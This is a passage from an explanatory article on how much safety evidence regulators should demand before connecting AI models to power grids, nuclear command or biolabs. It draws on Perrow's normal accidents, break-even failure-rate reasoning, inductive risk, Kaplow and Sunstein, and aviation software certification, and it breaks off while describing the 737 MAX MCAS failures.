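# Burden of proof for AI connected to nuclear command, power grids and biological laboratories

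## What does it mean to tie the burden of proof to an AI system's connections?

Whoever carries the burden of proof must supply the evidence for a decision, and the decision goes against them if they don't. In AI governance, people ask who should carry this burden and how heavy it should be when someone wants to connect a model to a catastrophic system, meaning one whose failure or misuse could kill very many people or disable a society. The usual examples are nuclear command, power grids and high-containment biological laboratories. One proposal is to require stronger evidence before deployment when the connection is closer. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines already do roughly this, asking for more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

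### One model, three jobs

Suppose a regional grid operator licenses one large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply) and gives it three jobs. It summarises maintenance logs. It reads alarms and recommends responses to the control-room staff. At some substations, it also opens and closes breakers without anyone approving each action.

Versions of the log job and the advisory job already exist. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a pilot at California's grid operator in which a language model looks for anomalies in maintenance requests and suggests next steps, while human operators make the final decision. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents eGridGPT, a control-room adviser from a US national laboratory that combines a language model with simulations of the grid.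 One of its intended uses is sorting alarms when they arrive at 1,000 an hour. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). The switching job is invented for this example, though Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes automation, "especially in emergency condition".

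A test of the model alone gives the same result for all three jobs, because the model is the same in each, but the consequences of an error differ. If the model gets 99 answers in 100 right, one log summary in a hundred has a mistake, which an engineer may catch the following week. In the switching job, the same error rate sends one command in a hundred to the wrong breaker.

The log job can still do harm, though. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan note that maintenance records feed the studies that operators and markets rely on, and that a single bad entry can be costly. If an engineer schedules an outage from a summary that left out a faulty transformer, the error still reaches the grid, but more slowly and through more people.

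### Who proves it, how strongly, and with what

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. The legal publisher Nolo notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. This also happens in debates about AI, where someone who calls for a "higher burden of proof" for AI on the grid usually means a higher standard. What kind of evidence counts is a separate question, because a test result, an operating record and a mathematical argument can support the same claim in very different ways.

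Each of these can change without changing the others. Suppose that, for the advisory job, the vendor must replay past storms in a simulator and show with 95% confidence that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 would have made matters worse.

If the burden moves to the regulator, the regulator must show, by the same replay and with the same confidence, that the rate is higher than that figure. If nobody runs the replay, the regulator then has to let the model into the control room, whereas the model would have stayed out if the burden were on the vendor.

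The duty could instead stay with the vendor while the required confidence rises from 95% to 99.9%, which changes the standard of proof. If the replayed cases are independent and resemble future ones, the vendor then needs about 6,900 recommendations without an error, up from about 3,000.

A regulator could also keep the vendor and the 95% but change the kind of evidence required, refusing simulator results and asking for months of shadow running, in which the model makes recommendations on live data and nobody acts on them. The regulator might also ask for a record from which an investigator could trace each recommendation back to its inputs. This would be hard to provide. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why.

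More of one kind of evidence may not make up for a lack of another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, criticises approaches that confuse safety with better functionality. A model can get better at reading alarms on average and still fail on the combination of alarms that precedes a blackout.

### Perrow's normal accidents

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of why a system's connections matter as well as the quality of its parts. The book grew out of the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

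Piccard's *Book Review* (2011) of the work retells the sequence. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked past some seals and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. Its light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the valve looked shut. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators later cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half the core melted. Staff could easily have handled any of the four failures separately, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, but nobody had foreseen all four together.

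Perrow described systems along two dimensions. Interactions are linear when a failure spreads along an expected, visible path, and complex when separate failures can combine in ways that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot see. Coupling is tight when processes will not wait, steps come in a fixed order, only one method works and there is little slack. It is loose when people have time to delay, substitute or improvise. Putting the two dimensions together gives his chart:

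| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Post office | University |

Perrow's own chart has many more entries, among them power grids, military early warning and DNA research.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw, even if everyone does their job well. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in these systems, not because they are frequent. By his estimates, as Piccard reports them, US nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. About a tenth were accidents, and perhaps 5% to 10% of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, came from unforeseen interactions. The rest of the accidents were ordinary component failures, which careful testing of parts can reduce.

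Perrow distrusted the natural response of adding safeguards, because each safeguard is another part with its own ways of failing. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow did not expect better management to solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to improvise, while complex interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement. He doubted that any organisation could do both at once.

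Perrow sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of doing without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he judged to have enormous potential for catastrophe and affordable alternatives. He wanted to restrict DNA research and some marine transport, and to tolerate and improve chemical plants and air traffic control. He still held this view after the Fukushima disaster, when he wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" (Perrow, 2011).

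If he was right, a sliding scale of evidence stops working for the most dangerous connections. No test report would be enough for some of them, because the worrying accident is the one nobody thought to test for, and the sensible course is to leave the connection out. But his verdicts depended on how practical the alternatives were as well as on coupling. A country cannot easily give up its power grid, but it can run the grid without having a language model operate the breakers.

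*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI, arguing that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder to understand and so more prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists remedies that follow from Perrow's analysis, including limits on AI's role in important functions and on its autonomy and speed.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

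The main reply to Perrow came from researchers who studied hazardous organisations with good safety records, including aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, firefighting teams and electricity grid management. They credited the good records to training, learning from near misses, backup systems and a commitment to safety at every level. On this view, complexity and tight coupling make an organisation's job harder but don't make disaster inevitable. Kroposki's slides describe utilities in these terms. Dietterich (2018) applies this idea to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Evidence about the model alone would then be incomplete, and a regulator would also want to know how the control room trains its staff and what it does after a near miss.

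Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They argue that the organisations with good safety records were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The staff of these organisations also knew nearly everything technical about their work, and control room staff cannot meet that condition if they cannot reconstruct what their AI system did.

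In their view, Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, backup systems. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or loosen the coupling.

This last point seems the most useful part of the dispute for AI. Physics determines much of the coupling inside a reactor, but people choose how tightly to couple a language model to a circuit breaker at each installation, and an inspector can examine that choice.

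### Five features of the connection

For an AI system, coupling means how directly and quickly its error can become a failure of the system behind it. Five features go a long way towards settling that. (Perrow would have filed the last two under complexity, but they help decide whether anything stops an error on its way.)

| Feature | Summarising logs | Advising staff | Switching equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
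| Authority to act | None | None on paper; in practice, as much as staff allow | Full |
| Time for correction | Days or weeks | Minutes, in an emergency | Seconds or less |
| Reversibility | Staff can go back to the original log | Staff can undo many steps if they notice in time | A breaker can close again; a wrecked transformer stays wrecked |
| Independence of the other safeguards | Good, while engineers still read the originals | Poor, if staff see the grid mainly through the model's summaries | Good only if the model cannot alter the protective relays |
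| Number of sites running the same model | Similar slips in many archives | Similar bad advice in several control rooms during one storm | Similar wrong commands at many substations at once |

The log job is loosely coupled and the switching job is tightly coupled. The advisory job is harder to classify because it has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. That approval may be an excellent check in quiet conditions but a weak one in an emergency. In a mock-up in Kroposki's slides, the assistant prompts the operator to answer yes or no to redispatching generation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, recommends decision-support tools partly because they let operators decide faster. An operator who approves every recommendation during a flood of alarms has in effect given the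 model the authority to act. A utility could measure this risk by slipping bad recommendations into training exercises and counting how many the staff reject.

Using one model for all three jobs also makes the safeguards less independent. If the model misreads a note about a damaged transformer, the same error can appear in the summary, the advice to the control room and the switching command. An engineer who compares the three will then find that they agree. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The same problem arises on a larger scale when many sites run the same model, and a single utility would have difficulty detecting it because the vendor is the one who knows which other sites run the model.

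The features can't be combined into a simple score. A model with full authority over one rural breaker, behind relays it cannot alter, may be less worrying than one that only gives advice in a national control centre. Still, a regulator can inspect the features. The more easily an error can get through, the rarer errors must be to keep accidents at a tolerable rate.

Regulators and developers already organise this sort of evidence in several ways. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, so the grid operator would need a separate argument for each job. An assurance level grades a component by how bad its failure could be and sets how much evidence the developer must produce, so the switching software would get a stricter grade than the software that summarises logs. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous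 ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards, whatever the model is connected to. The grid operator's model has the same abilities in all three jobs, so a capability threshold would treat it the same whether it summarises logs or opens breakers.

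## Why might a dangerous connection call for stronger evidence?

The usual argument is that a connection's benefits must be weighed against the harm it could do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes this as a simple rule for hazardous pursuits "from aviation to zoo-keeping": the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

### The break-even failure rate

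Let B be the yearly benefit of connecting an AI system and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let p be the number of serious AI failures a year, and c the chance that any one of them becomes the catastrophe. The expected loss is then p × c × L a year, and deployment pays on average only if B is larger than that. Rearranged:

p < B/(cL)

Coupling enters through c, which grows as fewer checks stand between the model and the equipment.

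As an illustration, suppose that for the grid operator's model B is $10 million and L, a major blackout, is $10 billion. If staff and relays stop all but one in 1,000 of the adviser's failures, c is 0.001. The limit is then $10 million divided by $10 million, so the adviser may fail once a year. If c is 0.1 for the controller that switches breakers, its limit is 0.01, or one failure in a hundred years. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from c, since the model, the benefit and the blackout are the same in both jobs.

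The vendor can therefore meet the limit by building a model that fails less often, or by lowering c with a delay or a relay that the model cannot alter. Lowering c may well be easier, and it may also be easier to prove, because nobody can watch a controller for centuries to see whether it fails once in a hundred years.

Estimating c is the weak point. Perrow worried about combinations of failures that nobody had foreseen, and an engineer's estimate of c will leave those out. The inputs can also be manipulated. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a way to assess changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a loss figure or a safety margin that favours approval. It recommends declaring the figures and the decision rule before anyone reads the results.

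### Confidence in the estimate

Under the formula, the tolerable failure rate should fall as the connection gets closer. People who ask for "stronger evidence" often also want more confidence that the true rate is below the limit. A regulator could ask for one without the other. It might set the limit at one failure a century and accept a rough estimate of the true rate, or allow one failure a year and require near certainty that the true rate is below that.

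Confidence matters even to someone who cares only about averages and decides by putting the best estimate of p into the formula. That estimate has to average over every possibility, including the possibility that the tests were misleading.

Suppose tests put the controller's failure rate at once in 1,000 years, ten times better than the limit, but there is a 5% chance that the simulator left out some important kind of storm and the true rate is once a year. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.051 failures a year, which is five times the limit. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance, so even a perfect score in the same simulator would leave the expected rate at about 0.05. To meet the limit, the vendor has to reduce the chance that the tests are misleading to below about 0.9%, which probably takes a different kind of evidence, such as shadow running on the live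 grid.

The adviser uses the same model, with the same uncertainty, but passes easily because its limit is one failure a year. So a closer connection calls for a more certain estimate as well as a lower failure rate.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is surely far larger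 than that. (This doesn't mean the collider was dangerous, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.)

### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

Waiting to connect an AI to a power grid is valuable when it brings information, because a regulator who refuses the connection now can still approve it next year, while deaths in a blackout are permanent.

Suppose further work has cut the chance that the controller is a bad one, which would fail once a year, to 0.5%. The average failure rate is now about 0.006 a year, so the controller passes. Suppose also that a three-month trial would reliably expose a bad controller, at a cost of $2.5 million in lost benefit. A bad controller would cost $1 billion a year on average, so the trial avoids an expected loss of $5 million in the first year alone. The operator should run the trial, even though connecting the controller immediately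 would also pay on average. For the adviser, the same trial would avoid an expected loss of only $50,000, so the operator should skip it.

Waiting is valuable only if the operator learns something in the meantime. A three-month delay costs $2.5 million even if nobody tests anything. Waiting is also worth less if the operator could learn as much by connecting one harmless breaker and disconnecting it at the first sign of trouble.

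People may also want more protection than average losses alone would justify. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs 20 cents less on average, but most people would take the certain loss, for much the same reason that they buy insurance. A society that feels this way about blackouts would set its limit below B/(cL), and how far below is a political choice.

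### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had reached a similar conclusion without the formula. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had required themselves to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

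The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The best-known objection to Rudner came from Jeffrey (1956), who argued that a scientist's job is to report how probable a hypothesis is, not to accept or reject it, and that whoever uses the probability decides what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be.

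Whether or not the objection holds for science, it does little to help an AI regulator. An evaluator can just report a number, but someone still has to approve or reject the connection.

The objection also assumes that scientists can produce the number without making such judgements. Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that they often can't, because they risk error when they choose methods and classify data as well as when they draw conclusions. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of rat livers. Pathologists re-evaluated the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 seven experts disagreed about how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority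 vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that evaluation.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, which may harm the public, while calling them all malignant will raise some false alarms, which may harm industry. Blinding the pathologists could not fully remove the problem, because rats on the higher doses had visible liver damage.

AI evaluators have to decide how to grade answers that experts disagree about. Suppose the grid adviser recommends something during a simulated storm that half the engineers consider reckless. If the evaluator counts it as acceptable, the measured failure rate is lower, and a regulator who sees only that rate won't know about the disagreement. Counting disputed answers as failures makes more sense for the controller than for the log job. The evaluator should at least report how they counted them.

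### Kaplow on the standard of proof

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) applies cost-benefit reasoning to courts and licensing bodies. By "burden of proof" he means the standard of proof. Most of the article concerns punishment for past acts, where the standard affects how people behave beforehand. Licensing nuclear plants, drivers or new drugs is simpler, because the decision itself determines whether the activity goes ahead.

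The right standard for licensing depends on how common harmful applications are compared with harmless ones, and on how strongly the evidence points to harm. It also depends on how the harm avoided by refusing a bad application compares with the benefit lost by refusing a good one. The greater the harm relative to the benefit, the less evidence of danger should be needed to refuse. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should be much surer that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

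US civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. That standard leaves out how large the harm and the benefit would be. A regulator who used it would connect the grid controller even if there were a 49% chance that it was the bad one, at an average net cost of roughly $480 million a year.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a comparable threshold for releasing AI models. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator should approve only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 in 100 or lower. Drug regulators also set statistical thresholds for the trials they accept, though on a different basis.

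Kaplow points out that high stakes alone don't justify a stricter standard, because scaling B and L by the same factor leaves B/(cL) unchanged. Anyone arguing for a stricter standard therefore has to show in each case that a closer connection adds more expected harm than benefit. That seems likely for many direct connections, where the AI saves a few minutes of staff time but removes the last check.

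A strict standard also discourages people from developing both good and bad products. For example, a vendor who expects a refusal may never build a safe controller.

None of this decides who must supply the evidence, because Kaplow treats the default, permission or prohibition, as immaterial to the calculation.

### The cost of delay and of the existing system

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity and calls for regulation even when the evidence of harm is speculative. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, takes roughly this position. Sunstein objects that the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing, and so the principle forbids them all. For example, slow drug approval protects some patients from badly tested drugs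 but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

Human grid operators also make mistakes, such as opening the wrong breaker. A rule that counts only the AI's failures could keep human operators in control even when the AI would do better.

The formula can take this into account. Suppose the existing arrangement fails p₀ times a year, and each failure has a chance c₀ of causing the same blackout. Replacing it removes that risk, so the limit becomes:

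p < B/(cL) + p₀c₀/c

If staff make one serious switching error every 20 years and c₀ is also 0.1, the controller's limit rises from 0.01 to 0.06 failures a year, or about one failure in 17 years. A larger c still lowers the limit. The vendor can use this higher limit only if the AI replaces the old source of error. If staff keep making their usual mistakes while working alongside the controller, its failures are added to theirs.

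The cost of delay depends on B, the benefit of using the AI. In the example, a ten-year delay costs $100 million, which is 1% of the cost of one blackout. But if the controller prevented deaths and damage worth $1 billion a year, it could cause one blackout every ten years and still break even, and a ten-year delay would cost as much as a blackout. Sunstein's objection is strongest in cases like that and weaker where the AI mainly saves labour.

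He does not object to weak versions of the principle, which only allow regulators to act without certainty. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. A rule for AI connections would require evidence of safety instead, but it could also proceed in steps, from shadow running to advice to control.

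### Losses without a clear upper limit

We can put a rough price on a regional blackout. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill most of the people alive, and some philosophers would also count everyone who might have lived later. As L grows without limit, B/(cL) shrinks towards zero. Even the log job then fails, because its c is never exactly zero. Refusing the AI may fail too, if a tired operator might miss a warning that the AI would have caught. If both choices risk an unlimited loss, we can't use this comparison to decide between them.

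Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than what is in the victim's wallet.

Sunstein discusses possible replies in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which is about situations where people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sometimes knowing the range of outcomes is enough to make a decision. In one of the article's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, so it should go ahead whatever the probabilities are.

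When the range is too wide for that, regulators may turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare recommends this approach for AI. But maximin can be ruinously expensive. A society that pays to eliminate every remote catastrophe might have no money left for ordinary hazards with a 90% chance of happening. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses, would apply it only to credible threats, which would at least exclude the mugger's.

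Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would give up by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. If connecting a model directly to a catastrophic system makes the worst case far worse and saves only a little staff time, it is sensible not to connect it. If the connection would also prevent many deaths, maximin gives much less reason to refuse it. But these judgements can become outdated. Earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks those examples now "look badly out of date".

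A regulator can also set a tolerable failure rate for the worst class of accident, as aviation authorities do, without putting a value on the loss.

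## How does aviation match evidence to the severity of failure?

Aircraft manufacturers bear the burden of proof, because a new airliner cannot carry passengers until its maker has shown the regulator that it is safe. The amount of evidence required for a piece of software depends on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The two most influential regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), use much the same procedure.

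### From an aircraft's functions to a software level

Engineers start with a list of the aircraft's functions, such as braking, controlling pitch and displaying altitude. For each function they ask what would happen if it stopped, if it started when it shouldn't, or if it gave wrong information without warning. A blank altitude display is usually less dangerous than two displays that agree on the wrong altitude, because the pilots can see that the blank one has failed. The danger can also depend on the phase of flight, since a fault that is a nuisance in cruise may be deadly just after take-off.

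The engineers then put each failure into one of five classes. The class sets a tolerable failure rate and, for software, an assurance level from A to E. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, the level determines which objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
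|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries; crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier crew workload | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D | 26 | 2 |
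| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes partly from accident records and partly from a convention, according to EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

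A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 3 million hours annually. At the limit, one type of catastrophic failure would happen about every 330 years, and all 100 types together would cause an accident about every three years. Unlike the break-even rate B/(cL), the limit doesn't depend on how useful the function is, so a manufacturer can't ask for a looser limit by citing the function's benefits.

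Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore rely on redundancy. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

Redundancy can also lower a software level. Under ARP4754, guidelines from the engineering body SAE International, a developer may build two independent programs to level B instead of one to level A if both must go wrong before the aircraft is lost. As *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes, software levels derive from these requirements on the whole system, so nobody can work out the level by reading the code.

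The severity of a failure also depends on the aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) suggests that level D may be enough for software that could make a small drone lose control, whereas the same failure on an airliner would be catastrophic.

### What the objectives require

At level D, a developer mainly has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements and that every version is under control. At level C, the developer must also trace each requirement to the source code and back, review the code, and show that the tests run every statement in it.

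Levels B and A require more thorough tests of the program's decisions. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the throttle is at idle and either the left or right wheel sensor detects the ground. At level B, the tests must make the whole condition come out true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, they must also show that each of the three inputs can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

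The amount of evidence doesn't rise in proportion to the danger. Moving from level D to level C more than doubles the number of objectives, while moving from B to A adds only two, even though the tolerable failure rate falls a hundredfold. One of the two is the four-test form of coverage, and the other is a check on any machine code that doesn't trace back to the source code. The larger change from B to A is that 12 more objectives need an independent check.

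### Why a software level is not a failure rate

DO-178C rules out reading level A as a guarantee that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers may not use a software level in a safety calculation the way they would use a pump's failure rate.

Pumps wear out, and maintenance records show how often. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when certain inputs trigger a mistake already in the program. Two computers running the same program will fail together on those inputs, so the calculation for the two pumps doesn't apply to them. Testing also can't directly confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so regulators accept evidence of careful work instead.

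Inferring that failures will be rare because the work was careful is a judgement. Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces one failure in a billion hours, or that meeting 62 produces one in 100,000. The best support for the system is the long safety record of airliners whose software developers followed it. A regulator can learn much less from that record about software that nobody wrote line by line.

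### Components that learn from data

In a conventional program, an inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. The FAA points out that inspectors can't do this with machine learning, because nobody can match requirements to a network's thousands of numerical weights. It concludes that its existing software guidance is "not adequate" for learned components.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to determinism, because DO-178C assumes that the same input will always give the same output. Engineers in the industry deny that their systems violate this assumption. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) quotes Kyle Ford of the avionics company Collins Aerospace as saying that a trained model is frozen before installation and then behaves identically every time. Ford is right about frozen models, but an inspector still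 can't tell why the weights would give a safe answer to an input that nobody tried.

Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much with a neural network. The network is mostly multiplication and addition with few decisions, so a single input may run nearly every line and reveal very little. The FAA also warns that engineers may be unable to identify a learned component's abnormal behaviour in advance, which makes failure analysis harder.

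EASA uses "learning assurance", which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. The developer has to define the component's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and show that the component performs well on data it has not seen. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives, since no finite set of tests covers every possible input. Mathematical proof can cover some of what testing misses. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for a collision-avoidance system. Such a proof covers every input in its stated range, but only for the properties that someone has specified.

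### EASA's limits on machine learning

Issue 02 of the agency's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) grades an AI system in two ways. One is the usual assurance level, based on the harm a failure could do. The other is how EASA divides authority between the person and the machine:

| AI level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The AI supplies information (1A) or helps the person choose (1B); the person decides and acts |
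| 2A and 2B | The AI may choose and carry out actions; the person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, with a person monitoring remotely |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with nobody involved |

The two grades can differ, since a system with no authority may still give advice on something that could destroy the aircraft. Every application needs a full analysis of its safety, security and ethics, but the depth of the remaining evidence depends on both grades.

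EASA then sets a ceiling on criticality. The table compares it with the ceiling in ARP6983/ED-324, a draft standard for machine learning in aviation written by committees of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. Air traffic systems have two separate scales, SWAL and AL, on which level 1 is the strictest.

| | Aircraft | Air traffic, SWAL scale | Air traffic, AL scale |
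|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, supervised learning (from labelled examples) | Not A or B | Not 1 or 2 | Not 1, 2 or 3 |
| EASA, unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data) | D only | 4 only | 5 only |
| Draft standard, supervised learning only | C at most | 2 at most | 3 at most |

For aircraft, the limits in both the draft standard and EASA's paper exclude supervised learning from any component whose failure could by itself be hazardous or catastrophic. For air traffic systems, the draft standard is less strict than EASA's paper.

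EASA set its ceiling because there is little operating experience with its guidance, and because no accepted means of showing compliance exists yet for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, for example in setting limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. Applicants carry the burden of proof and have no accepted way to show that learned components are safe enough for level A, so EASA does not accept them at that level, even though it has not found them too dangerous.

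The paper also bars developers from avoiding the ceiling by using redundancy to lower the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component, which ARP4754 would allow for ordinary software. This seems sensible while nobody can say much about how two learned components might fail together. EASA says it will revisit the limits as experience grows.

Issue 02 deferred reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to a later edition. Developers commonly use it to train large language models, so Issue 02 probably would not have covered a model like the grid operator's. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Comments closed on August 12.

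According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of that draft, EASA also proposes a "net safety benefit" credit. An AI system that makes flying safer overall could drop one assurance level, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. This would add some cost-benefit reasoning to a system that has mostly ignored benefits, and partly address Sunstein's complaint about rules that count only the new technology's risks.

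### From guidance to rules

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal classifies systems by their authority, with safety impact as a further criterion. It keeps the idea of an initial limit on criticality and bars safety-related systems from learning in service, so a developer must retrain the model offline and put the new version through a controlled change process.

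The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake, whereas EASA's Level 2 would allow some. The association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers.

A second EASA proposal will fit the general framework to particular parts of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September EASA had not published it or answered the comments on the first proposal. The SAE and EUROCAE committees had aimed to publish their standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of December 31.

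The FAA works case by case. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that are frozen before use, because those rules require a system to do its job safely whatever technology it uses. For each project, the agency and the company agree on the evidence required in an "issue paper". The FAA wants experience with less critical functions before it considers more critical ones, and its roadmap sets no dates for AI's adoption (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). Collins Aerospace spent over a year working with the agency on its first machine-learning component, which calculates the best cruising altitude. In the panel discussion reported by Evans, Ford said the company had chosen a modest function to test the certification process itself.

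### The hazard class of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

This approach depends on classifying each failure correctly, and the manufacturer proposes the classification. On the 737 MAX, Boeing classified failures of a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as less severe than they were. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

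The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

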